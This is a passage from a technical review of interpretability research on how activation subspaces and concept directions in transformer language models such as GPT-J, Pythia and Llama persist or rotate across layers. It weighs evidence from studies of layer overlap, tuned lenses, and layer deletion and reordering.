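| 12 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

After 12 steps in one plane, the direction has turned by 168 degrees. It points almost opposite to where it started but lies along nearly the same line. Reversing a direction doesn't change its principal angle with another, so the principal angle between the first and last directions is only 12 degrees.

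The same arithmetic applies to a 32-dimensional subspace if all its directions behave alike. Thomas's data fit three patterns of turning, and interpolating the missing values in the table gives rough estimates for each in GPT-J. If the subspace turned in a new direction at every step, the overlap would be about 0.63 between layers 14 and 27, and 0.16 between layers 1 and 27, not far above the chance level of 0.075. If the turns continued in one plane, the subspace at layer 14 would be perpendicular to the one at layer 19. If the turns cancelled, the overlap could stay above 0.9 throughout the second half of the layers.

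We can't tell from the updates themselves which case applies. Lombardo and colleagues found that each update in their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to. An update can be perpendicular to the current vector and still continue an earlier turn, so this result doesn't establish the case of fresh directions. For example, suppose a block adds 0.25 · (−b, a) to every vector (a, b). The update is always perpendicular to its input, and each such block turns the vector by another 14 degrees in the same plane.

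Some evidence from other models suggests that the turns from layer to layer do not simply cancel. In Pythia 12B, the similarity between layers' covariance matrices fell steadily with the distance between layers once Belrose and colleagues removed two outlier dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the dense directions that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied form separate early, middle and late groups. For GPT-J, Thomas's 28 bases could answer the question without another run of the model. They allow 378 comparisons between layers, of which only 27 are between neighbours.

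### The jump at the first block

The overlap of 0.111 between layers 0 and 1 rules out a single subspace that runs from the embeddings to the output, unless later blocks turn the activations back. Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that the first block turns vectors that represent the current token towards vectors that predict the next one.

A bigram prediction uses only the current token. "York" is likely after "New", for example, whatever came earlier. Chang and Bergen searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of weights that could still make bigram predictions when all other weights, except those in the embeddings and normalisations, were set to zero. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17 percent of the weights gave losses on individual tokens that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's losses. The first block's feed-forward part contained more of these weights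 than any other part of the model.

Chang and Bergen then measured how far each layer's vectors are rotated from the token embeddings and from the final layer's vectors. For each layer, they used 128,000 tokens to fit one linear map back to the embeddings and another forward to the final layer. The eigenvalues of such a map are complex numbers whose angles describe how far it rotates different parts of the space, and they took the median angle. In GPT-2 large, the first of the 36 blocks raised the median rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowered the median rotation forward to the final layer by about a third, from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

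These rotation angles differ from principal angles, because a map can turn every vector by 90 degrees within a plane without moving the plane itself. But Chang and Bergen also compared covariance matrices, which depend on the directions a layer uses, and in Pythia 1B the embeddings had low similarity with every later layer. The largest model they studied has about a billion parameters, so applying the result to GPT-J is a plausible extrapolation.

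This result fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-J's later layers share directions for token identity. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so vectors that have turned towards the next token can still differ according to the current one.

Training seems to determine where the new directions point, but a sharp break can occur without training, as one did at the first block of untrained OLMo 3 7B.

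One subspace can persist through the whole depth of a network because the layers do almost nothing. As a control, Chang and Bergen kept only a random set of weights in Pythia 1B, the same size as the bigram set. The covariance similarity between all layers was close to 1, because so few weights barely change the vectors.

### Token trajectories in GPT-2 medium

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, studied all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, which has a width of 1024. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each piece through the network. Their activation matrices therefore have one row per piece of text, whereas Thomas's have one row per token of a single text.

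Sarfati and colleagues found that the leading singular vectors turned only slightly from one layer to the next. When they kept only the 256 strongest directions after each layer, the KL divergence between the model's new and original outputs was about 10 percent of the typical value for unrelated inputs. If those 256 directions were the same at every layer, three quarters of the model's dimensions would be unnecessary, which they consider unrealistic. They conclude that the trajectories follow a manifold of about 256 dimensions that curves through the full space.

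Their conclusion is plausible, but part of the argument for it is weak. They report that the leading directions between layers 1 and 24 eventually require all 1024 coordinates. But almost any direction has non-zero entries in all 1024 coordinates, even one that stays the same across layers. A better test would be to pool the 24 bases and count how many dimensions they span together. A count close to 256 would mean that one subspace serves the whole network, while a count close to 1024 would mean that the subspace drifts through the full 1024-dimensional space.

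Sarfati and colleagues also replaced the weights of layers 13 to 24 with random ones. The trajectories then scattered around their layer 12 positions instead of continuing along their path. The trained model therefore learned the movement in its second half, although a subspace could easily persist even through random layers.

They describe the trained movement with a simple model. To predict a vector several layers ahead, they express it in the current layer's singular directions, scale each coordinate by the ratio of the singular values, and rebuild the vector from the later layer's directions. The errors look like random noise. Oddly, their variance depends only on the layer being predicted, not on how many layers the prediction skips. This may be because the method matches directions by rank, so if two weak directions swap places between neighbouring layers, the prediction goes wrong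 after a single step.

### Readout subspaces across depth

Lombardo and colleagues compared a different kind of subspace at every pair of layers, not just at neighbouring ones. They trained a tuned lens for each layer, which corrects the layer's vector h:

corrected vector = (I + A) h + b

They trained A and b on 226 million tokens to match the model's final predictions. A singular value decomposition of A gives the input directions along which the correction is largest, and the first k span the readout subspace.

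The mean cosine between neighbouring readout subspaces rose in the early layers, stayed nearly level through the middle and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues divided each model's depth at the two bends in this curve:

| Part of the curve | Average share of depth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 19.8% | 6.9 |
| Plateau | 59.0% | 12.4 |
| Fall | 21.2% | 8.6 |

The percentages depend on model depth. Across Qwen2.5 models, each additional layer lengthened the plateau by about 0.89 layers but did not lengthen the fall. In OLMo2, each additional layer lengthened the plateau by 0.62 layers. The plateau would therefore probably take up more than 59 percent of a much deeper model's depth.

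Even on the plateau, neighbouring layers can have very similar subspaces without the same subspace persisting from one end to the other. For small k, Lombardo and colleagues report that similarities between pairs of layers vary widely, which they take as a sign of well-separated subspaces. The differences necessarily shrink as k grows, because large subspaces overlap by chance. Random subspaces have a mean cosine of about 0.19 when k is 5 percent of the width and 0.33 when it is 15 percent.

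A layer's readout subspace can differ completely from its activation subspace. Suppose every token has a component of length 100 along e₁, and a component of length 1 along e₂ determines the next token. The strongest activation direction is e₁. If the final readout uses e₃ for the component that determines the next token, the lens has to map e₂ to e₃, so the leading readout direction is e₂. The activation subspace depends on the text and the length of the vectors, while the readout subspace also depends on which directions the final readout uses.

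The name is also slightly misleading because A describes only the correction. If a layer already held its prediction exactly where the final readout reads it, A would be zero, and the readout subspace would be arbitrary even though the prediction was perfectly readable. This matters most in the last layers, where intermediate vectors are closest to the form the readout uses. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the fall in similarity there as a turn towards the final readout, but part of the fall could be noise in a shrinking correction. Either way, it does not contradict the high overlaps in GPT-J's last layers, since the two measurements concern different directions.

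### How far single concepts turn

The direction that represents a concept often changes greatly with depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 concepts, such as urgency, negation and sarcasm, through 29 models. A concept's direction at a layer is the average vector of about 250 passages that express the concept minus the average vector of matched passages that do not. Henry then divided the layers into segments, each around a peak in the separation between the two groups.

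The direction at the start of a segment had an average cosine of only 0.285 with the direction at the end. The average was 0.103 in GPT-2 and 0.258 in OPT 6.7B. GPT-J was not among the models, but Pythia 6.9B, which is similar in size and also runs attention and feed-forward in parallel, averaged 0.239. Sampling error is probably not the main cause of the low cosines, because estimates from separate halves of the passages had a cosine of about 0.97 with each other in most of the models tested. However, Henry measured that agreement where the groups separate best, and estimates at the start of a segment are likely to be noisier.

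Henry places the end of a concept's main segment between 63 percent of depth, for specificity, and 91 percent, for the severity of a threat. These figures are biased towards late layers because the last segment always ends at the last layer. The end of a segment also doesn't clearly mark where the direction becomes stable. When a segment ended before the last layer, the direction there had an average cosine of 0.83 with the direction at the next layer, and Henry did not measure whether it lasted to the output.

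In the second version of the paper, from August 2026, Henry also withdrew the main evidence that these endpoints are special. He had removed concept directions at the ends of segments and at other layers of similar depth, and measured how much the separation at the final layer shrank. When both sets had the same number of layers, removal at the segment ends shrank the separation more in 53 percent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

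Some directions persist across many layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studied steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Most became nearly perpendicular to their earlier-layer versions with depth, but one, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3 12B, steering vectors for three different prompt cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would have cosines near 0.

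Concept directions can also rotate together. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 and fitted a rotation between layers using only ordinary token vectors. The same rotation predicted how the concept directions would change, with an R² of 0.93. Each direction changed, but the angles between them mostly stayed the same. The risk-taking study also found that its steering directions kept their relations to one another as they rotated.

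### Turning inside a fixed subspace

The relation between two concept directions can change from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated the direction from the average vector for false statements to the average for true ones. The two directions were nearly parallel early in the network. From about layer 9 they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite.

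Each comparison is between two directions at the same layer, so it does not measure how far either one moves from layer to layer. But for the angle between them to grow from near 0 to near 180 degrees, the two directions together must turn by almost 180 degrees. The researchers summarised the change as the largest drop in cosine from the first half of the layers to the second, which can be at most 2. The drop averaged 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for a task about seeing a table from another person's side. It was 1.16 for agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, but that was no larger than expected from randomly shuffled true and false labels (p = 0.63).

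Such a reversal could happen inside an activation subspace that stays fixed. Suppose e₁ and e₂ are among a layer's 32 strongest directions, and in their plane true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). Over the next layers, both groups rotate 180 degrees within that plane and swap places. If other variation keeps both directions strong throughout, the overlap remains 1.

A concept's direction can change a lot within a fixed 32-dimensional subspace. Two random directions in such a subspace have an average absolute cosine of about 0.14, so Henry's average of 0.285 is compatible with a fixed subspace. A concept may also lie mostly outside the strongest 32 directions, in which case the overlap doesn't limit its movement. One could distinguish these cases by calculating how much of the concept direction's squared length falls within the activation subspace at each layer.

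### Does early information reach the output?

Even if a subspace persists, its original contents may not, because later blocks can write new information into the same directions. Oskin tested whether the final answer comes from rotating earlier content into place or from adding new content, and found that in small models much of it is not carried through the depth. Over the last few layers, the best rotation accounted for only 38 percent of the change. About 64 percent of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply, and the vectors grew 1.74-fold, which a rotation cannot cause. On average, the model's final prediction reached the top rank and stayed there from layer 9 of 12, and at 39 percent of positions it did so only at the last layer.

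*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) follows information across layers, whichever directions it occupies. It fits a low-rank linear map from the vectors at one layer to those at a later layer, then checks how well the map predicts a given feature. If the prediction fails, later blocks probably computed the feature. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because the fitted map can do some of the computing too. For example, Chang and Bergen applied a linear map directly to Pythia 1B's input embeddings, before any block had run, and it produced bigram predictions whose losses had a correlation of 0.94 with the real bigram losses.

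## Does high overlap mean that layers do little?

High overlap does not mean that layers do little. The overlap ignores where the tokens lie within the activation subspace, so a block can move them a lot within the subspace without moving the subspace itself.

Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in some plane of the residual stream. A block keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with the product of the two. This moves the tokens to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), swapping the third and fourth. They still span the same plane, so the overlap at k = 2 is exactly 1. But the second coordinate now indicates whether the original coordinates had the same sign, which no linear readout could have extracted from the original vectors.

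Much of a block's effect may also be in directions too weak to be included in the comparison, since GPT-J cannot function with only its 32 strongest directions. Researchers have to remove a block, move it or change its input to find out how much it matters.

### Skipping and reordering layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from trained transformers and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. In 2016, Veit and colleagues had found a similar result in image classifiers with residual connections, but networks without such connections were not robust to losing a layer.

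Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters. When a model has many layers, a small loss of accuracy from deleting one is weak evidence that the layer does nothing, since deleting one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, for example, removes only about 2 percent of its blocks.

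The importance of the first layer fits the low overlap across GPT-J's first block. The last block can't be checked the same way because Thomas's final comparison is between the inputs of the last two blocks and leaves out the last block's output.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and tested it on five benchmarks without retraining. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

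- replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, which soon reduced the model to guessing
- skipping the middle layers
- running them in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order
- running them in parallel three times, with the average fed back in each time

If the middle layers did nothing useful, running them in the wrong order would not beat skipping them. If they all did the same thing, copies of the centre layer should have been good substitutes. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it. (The copying result is a little less decisive than it looks, since applying one layer's update many times could push a vector too far even if its neighbours do similar work.)

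The order of the layers also matters more for some tasks than for others. Scores on mathematics and abstract reasoning fell fastest under most of the changes. Running layers in parallel failed on mathematical word problems, while other scores declined gradually. A model can therefore tolerate these changes on ordinary text and still need its layers in sequence for harder problems.

### How far each token turns

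The angle between a token's vectors before and after a block measures movement that subspace overlap can miss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured this angle for two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vectors by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned them by roughly 26 degrees (0.45 radians).

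For about 0.4 percent of tokens, the vector stopped changing direction early. The tokens that the researchers checked were the first in their documents. Massive activations could explain this, because an update of ordinary length barely changes the direction of an extremely long vector.

A turn of 26 degrees is not negligible, because an update perpendicular to the vector must be about half as long as the vector to turn it that far.

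Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. By that rule, a 48-layer model would turn its vectors by about 13 degrees per layer, which raises the cosine from 0.90 to 0.97. The turns would still add up to the same total. High similarity between neighbouring layers in a deep model may therefore mean only that the model computes in smaller steps.

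Liu and colleagues suggest that most middle layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. In a model with L layers, suppose each layer contributes an error of size 1/L and the errors are independent. Some of them cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of layers:

total error ≈ √L × 1/L = 1/√L

Near the best possible output, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to 1/L. Liu and colleagues fitted 203 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which come in many sizes, and found that this part fell as L^−1.2, with a standard error of 0.3 in the exponent.

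One alternative to averaging is that each layer takes one step along a smooth path. In small artificial networks, learning a smooth path gave an exponent of about −3 once training had converged, while learning a path with independent random steps gave about −1. This favours averaging, but not conclusively, because the smooth case also gave about −1 when the networks had to learn sharply peaked probabilities and had not finished training. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked.

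If the averaging account is right, each layer contributes little on its own, but together the layers cancel errors that would return if many of them were removed. Liu and colleagues also allow that layers may form groups with different functions. When they traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", one group of layers gathered information about the Space Needle and a later group used it to produce the city's name.

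### Do later layers depend on what earlier layers write?

If each middle layer made its own small correction regardless of the others, a block's update would be the same whether or not the previous block had run. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested this in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. For two neighbouring blocks with updates f₁ and f₂, they calculated

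f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)

The score is the length of the difference between the second block's normal update and its update when the first block is skipped, divided by the length of the normal update. For example, if the second block's update is normally (3, 4) but is (3, 0) without the first block, the difference has length 4, the normal update has length 5, and the score is 0.8.

The average score for neighbouring pairs was between 0.30 and 0.43 at the start of training, or at the earliest checkpoint available, and between 0.52 and 0.80 in the trained models. Some dependence therefore exists before the model has learned much, but training strengthens it.

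Kim and Lim extended the score to sets of up to six neighbouring layers by subtracting everything that smaller sets explain. The six-layer score rose from 0.02 to 1.40 in Pythia-6.9B and from 0.03 to 0.37 in Amber-7B. It can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the update. Each six-layer score combines 64 runs, nearly all with at least one layer missing, so it partly reflects how trained layers react to inputs they never normally receive.

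To see whether this dependence affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted the joint component from the residual stream and let the rest of the model run. Subtracting the three-layer component multiplied Pythia-6.9B's perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. Subtracting the joint component raised perplexity more in all 35 comparisons, though in Amber-7B the factor for three layers was only 1.8, compared with 1.05 for the random vector. But a random vector is a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, it lies almost entirely outside the few directions in which activations are strong. A random vector from the layer's own activation subspace would be a fairer comparison.

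These findings make it less plausible that the middle layers make independent errors that average out. In Pythia-410M, which both studies included, skipping a block changes the next block's update by about 0.6 of that update's length. Averaging requires the layers' errors to be independent, not their updates, so both studies could still be right. But independent errors are less likely when each layer responds so strongly to the one before.

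Kim and Lim found some support for the idea that layers with high overlap do little. Pairs of layers with higher CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the tokens, tended to depend less on each other in all seven models, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. In Pythia and OLMo, removing groups of similar layers also did less damage. In Amber-7B, however, CKA hardly predicted the damage. Removing the two neighbouring layers that were safest by CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair that was riskiest by CKA raised it only to 26.9.

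### Redundancy depends on the test

Even when researchers test layers directly, they can get different answers about which ones are redundant. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests. Replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of another, so the overwritten layer's function is lost. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run. Garcia scored each change by the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical.

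In GPT-2 Medium, the two tests agreed. Replacement gave a divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, and the best pair, layers 4 and 5, scored 0.036. In Pythia-1.4B, which also has 24 layers, interchange found 14 pairs below 0.05, but replacement found none. Neighbouring layers there can often swap positions, but one can't replace the other. This gap between the tests was small in the untrained model and about 12 times larger by the end of training.

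Garcia scored replacement by the worse of its two directions, which widens the gap somewhat. Averaging the two directions instead would lower the typical replacement score in Qwen3-8B by about a third, which is too little to explain the average 4.5-fold gap in Pythia-1.4B.

Layers can behave similarly without having similar weights. When Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677 percent, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by 5 percent.

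Garcia also used several scores to choose which layers to remove. One of them, Block Influence, selects the layers whose outputs point most nearly in the same direction as their inputs, so removing those layers is the closest to a direct test of whether layers that change little matter little. The table shows how much perplexity rose after three layers were removed.

| How the three layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
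|---|---|---|
| Least damage when interchanged | 10% | 40% |
| Least damage when replaced | 48% | 39% |
| Smallest change in direction (Block Influence) | 20% | 490% |
| Highest CKA similarity | 24% | not reported |
| One random choice | 17% | 40% |

In both models, the layers that changed the vectors' direction least were worse choices to remove than a random set. In Llama, these were layers 2, 3 and 5, so small changes early in the network can be essential to later layers. Block Influence is still somewhat useful. It identified the best single layer to remove from Qwen, and in Pythia-1.4B its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the damage from removing a layer. The overlap of activation subspaces is probably a worse guide than either Block Influence or CKA, because both detect at least some movement within a fixed subspace.

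### Which texts are nearest to each other?

If middle layers made only minor adjustments, texts whose vectors are close at one layer should stay close at later layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this in 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the last token's vector at every layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

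For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B shared none of their ten nearest neighbours. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a different company's model, shared seven of its ten neighbours with Llama's layer 10. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average.

Layers at similar relative depths in different models were more similar than layers at different depths. Because separately trained models go through similar sequences of changes with depth, those changes are unlikely to be random drift.

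This is evidence that the layers are not idle, but it does not show how much the tokens move within a fixed subspace, because the subspace may have rotated over the 20 blocks between layers 10 and 30. Later layers were also relatively similar to one another, so the arrangement of texts changes less there. For random strings of characters, however, early and late layers both grouped strings by their last few characters, and the correspondence between relative depths disappeared.

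### Separating what is new from what is carried forward

A more direct way to find a layer's contribution is to predict its vectors from an earlier layer and examine what the prediction misses. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant:

later vector = A × earlier vector + c + remainder

In the four-token example, this method detects a change that the overlap misses. The first coordinate is fully predictable. The second is the product of the original two and is uncorrelated with both, so its best affine prediction is always 0. Half the variance is therefore new, even though the overlap is 1. The remainder can miss real changes, because it contains only what an affine map of the earlier vector cannot predict. For example, a block that reversed every vector would leave no remainder. The remainder also includes information that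 attention has brought in from other tokens.

Poduval and colleagues fitted the maps on 500,000 tokens, using layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B. The maps explained a large fraction of the variance, though in Gemma this fraction was smaller for layers further apart. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the remainders and compared them with ordinary ones trained on the full vectors. Their method rebuilds a later layer by applying the affine map to the rebuilt earlier layer and adding the rebuilt remainder.

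In Pythia, this method recovered 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary autoencoders. But when the rebuilt vectors replaced the originals at all four layers, the model predicted better with this method than with ordinary autoencoders, provided that each autoencoder had received the original vectors as input. With 320 active directions per layer, the loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model. When each autoencoder instead received vectors already altered by earlier replacements, the method outperformed ordinary autoencoders only if enough directions were active. In Gemma, it roughly halved the added loss even with these altered inputs.

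The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its version of a later layer can use the active directions of all the earlier selected layers. Still, it recovered less variance yet preserved the predictions better, which fits earlier evidence from GPT-J that weak directions can matter a lot.

The remaining interpretation of high overlap is that neighbouring layers use a shared workspace. This helps explain why a middle block can still use a vector that skipped a block or passed through the neighbouring blocks in the wrong order. Overlap does not measure how much a block computes or whether the model could do without it. Deleting each of GPT-J's 28 blocks in turn and comparing the damage with the overlap across that block would show whether the two are related.

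## Does the pattern hold across texts and model families?

The subspaces of neighbouring layers probably overlap strongly for most texts and in most GPT-style models, because the overlap comes largely from residual addition. However, the direct evidence comes from only one text in one model. Indirect evidence suggests that the subspace at a given layer differs partly between texts, and that the depth at which layers begin to share a subspace varies between model families.

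### Three separate claims

Calling the pattern general could mean any of these:

- Within a single text of any kind, neighbouring layers overlap strongly.
- Different texts have the same activation subspace at a given layer.
- Different models have the same profile, with low overlap at the start and high overlap later.

Subspaces can match across layers within each text but differ between texts. For example, if a mathematical text uses the direction e₁ at every layer and a recipe uses an orthogonal direction e₂ at every layer, the overlap between layers is 1 within each text, but the overlap between the two texts is 0.

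Thomas's method can build each layer's basis from the previous one if neighbouring layers overlap within a text, but it can keep the same bases for all inputs only if different texts share a subspace. Thomas does not assume they do, and warns that a basis may become stale when, for example, a model moves from writing code to explaining it in English.

Thomas used a single 512-token input that mixed four subjects, so the result cannot establish any of the three claims in general. Pooling texts can also create an overlap that none of them has alone. Suppose the mathematical tokens lie along e₁ at one layer and e₂ at the next, while the recipe tokens lie along e₂ and then e₁. Each text alone has an overlap of 0 at k = 1, but the pooled subspace at k = 2 is the same plane at both layers, so its overlap is 1.

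The four subjects are not independent tests either, because attention carries information from earlier subjects into the tokens of later ones. A subject whose tokens concentrate in a few directions can also take up many of the 32 places, so the mean may be a poor measure of the others.

### A design that would separate them

A better experiment would run each kind of text, or domain, through the model on its own, with at least two samples per domain taken from different documents. With a basis for every sample at every layer, the researcher could make four kinds of comparison:

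| Texts compared | Layers compared | What the overlap measures |
|---|---|---|
| One sample with itself | Neighbouring | Coherence within a text, as Thomas measured it |
| Two samples from one domain | Same | How well a sample determines the subspace |
| Two samples from one domain | Neighbouring | Change between layers, without the peculiarities that one sample carries through both |
| Samples from two domains | Same | Whether the domains share a subspace |

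Suppose the results, from top to bottom, were 0.97, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.50. Moving to the next layer would then lower the result barely more than changing the sample does (0.79 against 0.80), so the layers really would be similar. Changing the domain would lower it much more, to 0.50, so a basis fitted to recipes would fit code poorly at any layer.

A second check uses held-out text. The researcher fits a basis to one sample and calculates what fraction of the squared length of another sample's vectors it captures, at the same layer and at the next. Unlike the overlap, this fraction gives more weight to strong directions and hardly changes when two directions of nearly equal strength swap places at the cut-off.

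Comparisons between texts need to control for vocabulary, since the strongest directions in GPT-J probably depend largely on which tokens occur. At layer 0, the overlap between two texts depends only on their choice of words. If two domains are no more different at layer 15 than at layer 0, vocabulary may explain the whole difference. A stricter test would use only tokens that both domains contain, such as "the", "of" and commas, with equal numbers of each from both domains.

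Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, used a similar baseline for images. Radwan pooled the features of five image models and compared their 16 strongest directions across photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscopy. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.26 for the same analysis of raw pixels and 0.19 for random 16-dimensional subspaces. The score also rose steadily with the number of directions, from 0.55 at 4 to 0.79 at 64, so comparisons between domains need the same k throughout. (Radwan's score is based on CKA, so these values are not mean cosines.)

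The samples must also be large enough. *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026), a paper on adapting language models with little data, reports principal-angle cosines above 0.93 once the subspaces were fitted to 128 examples, and the subspaces were still converging at 512. Those subspaces depend on a training signal as well as activations, but if activation subspaces behave similarly, sampling error alone could produce differences as large as those Thomas found between GPT-J's later layers.

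### Do different texts share a subspace at the same layer?

The closest evidence for GPT-J comes from neuroscience. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to a podcast, listening to stories or watching the film *Cars 2*. They first reduced the activations to their leading principal components, the directions in which the centred activations vary most. For every pair of datasets, in both directions, components fitted to one dataset's words recovered the predictions for the other less efficiently than components fitted to that other dataset itself.

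The models included GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, each at five depths. All three datasets consist of spoken English, so prose and code would presumably differ more than these datasets do. The score reflects only directions that help predict brain activity, which form a small part of the activations. For the podcast, a subspace chosen to predict brain activity needed about 20 dimensions, while principal components generally needed hundreds. The result is therefore evidence against one fixed subspace per layer, but it does not measure how far the subspaces rotate.

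*SAKI-RoPE* (2026) comes closer to the crossed design, though for attention keys, the vectors used to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. It reports all nine combinations of fitting and testing on literature, Darwin's *Origin of Species* and Python code. Fitting on one kind of prose and testing on the other lowered recall, the share of the right keys that a compressed index finds, by 0.05 to 0.07. Switching between prose and code lowered it by 0.08 to 0.17. For keys, at least, a small sample of the right text can work better than a large sample of another kind. Fitting on the first 512 tokens of the literary text gave a recall of 0.746, higher than all but one of the results from eight times as much mismatched text.

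The results of compression experiments also depend on the text used. *CARE* (2026) describes a low-rank version of attention for Llama-3.1-8B that relies on the covariance of activations on a chosen text. At rank 256, the model scored 55.3 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when the covariance came from MMLU questions, but 37.7 percent when it came from Wikipedia. In *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal*, accuracy on maths word problems fell by 1.7 points when the subspaces were fitted to a different set of maths problems, 5.1 points when they were fitted to science questions and 7.1 points when they were fitted to sentiment classification.

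These are losses in performance, which can be large even when the subspaces differ only in a few important directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the overlaps themselves, between domains in an instruction-tuned model with a width of 5120. Each subspace has four dimensions and describes contrasts in persona, style or topic. Between medicine and code, the mean squared cosine was 0.48 for persona, 0.77 for style and 0.44 for topic. The values for finance and code, and for sports and code, were within about 0.05 of these. Random four-dimensional subspaces would average 4/5120, or about 0.0008.

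So domains can share a lot of structure while their subspaces are far from identical. Even the style subspaces, the most similar of the three, differ by a typical angle of about 28 degrees. Contrasts probably overestimate how similar whole activation subspaces are, because they isolate something that every domain has. The strongest directions of running text, by comparison, also reflect each domain's vocabulary. This explanation is a guess that the crossed design would test.

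### Short prompts in Llama and Qwen

Outside GPT-J, the best evidence of high overlap between layers comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They studied six models without instruction tuning from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 series. Each prompt gave up to 48 examples of a description followed by an arrow and the word it describes, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", then a new description and an arrow for the model to complete. The words came from a list of 1,854 everyday objects.

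Xu and colleagues built a matrix at each layer from the vectors at the final arrow, with one row per object. They centred each matrix, kept enough directions to capture 95 percent of the variance, and compared all pairs of layers by mean squared cosine. In Llama-3.1 70B, overlap was low until about layer 36 to 40 of 80 and consistently high after that. The other models also changed from low to high overlap, but at different depths. Xu and colleagues show these overlaps as heat maps without printed values, so we can't compare them numerically with GPT-J.

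The number of directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance rose sharply at about the same depth as the overlap did. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance, so this may account for part of the rise in overlap.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on four other tasks: naming antonyms, the capitals of countries, the countries where landmarks are and the states where national parks are. Together with the earlier task, this gives evidence from five kinds of prompt that the subspaces of neighbouring layers overlap when the text is all of one kind. The results don't show whether antonym prompts and capital prompts use the same subspace.

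Thomas's subspaces come from running text, where each row belongs to a different token and much of the variation probably reflects which token it is. In these prompts, every row belongs to the same token, the arrow, so anything that distinguishes the rows must have arrived through attention from the description. High overlap can therefore arise even when the current token doesn't vary.

For the same reason, the low overlap in early layers does not confirm the jump at GPT-J's first block. In Llama and Qwen models, every arrow starts as the same vector, so the centred matrix at layer 0 is all zeros and has no activation subspace. In the next few layers, the arrow's vector is only beginning to include information about the description, so its subspace could change quickly there even if the subspace of ordinary text did not.

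Xu and colleagues then looked for patterns across objects that all the later layers share, using a version of canonical correlation for more than two layers. The table shows the layers they selected for each model and the number of dimensions they found. The last column gives the mean squared cosine expected between two random subspaces of that size.

| Model | Selected layers | Start, as share of depth | Dimensions / width | Chance level |
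|---|---|---|---|---|
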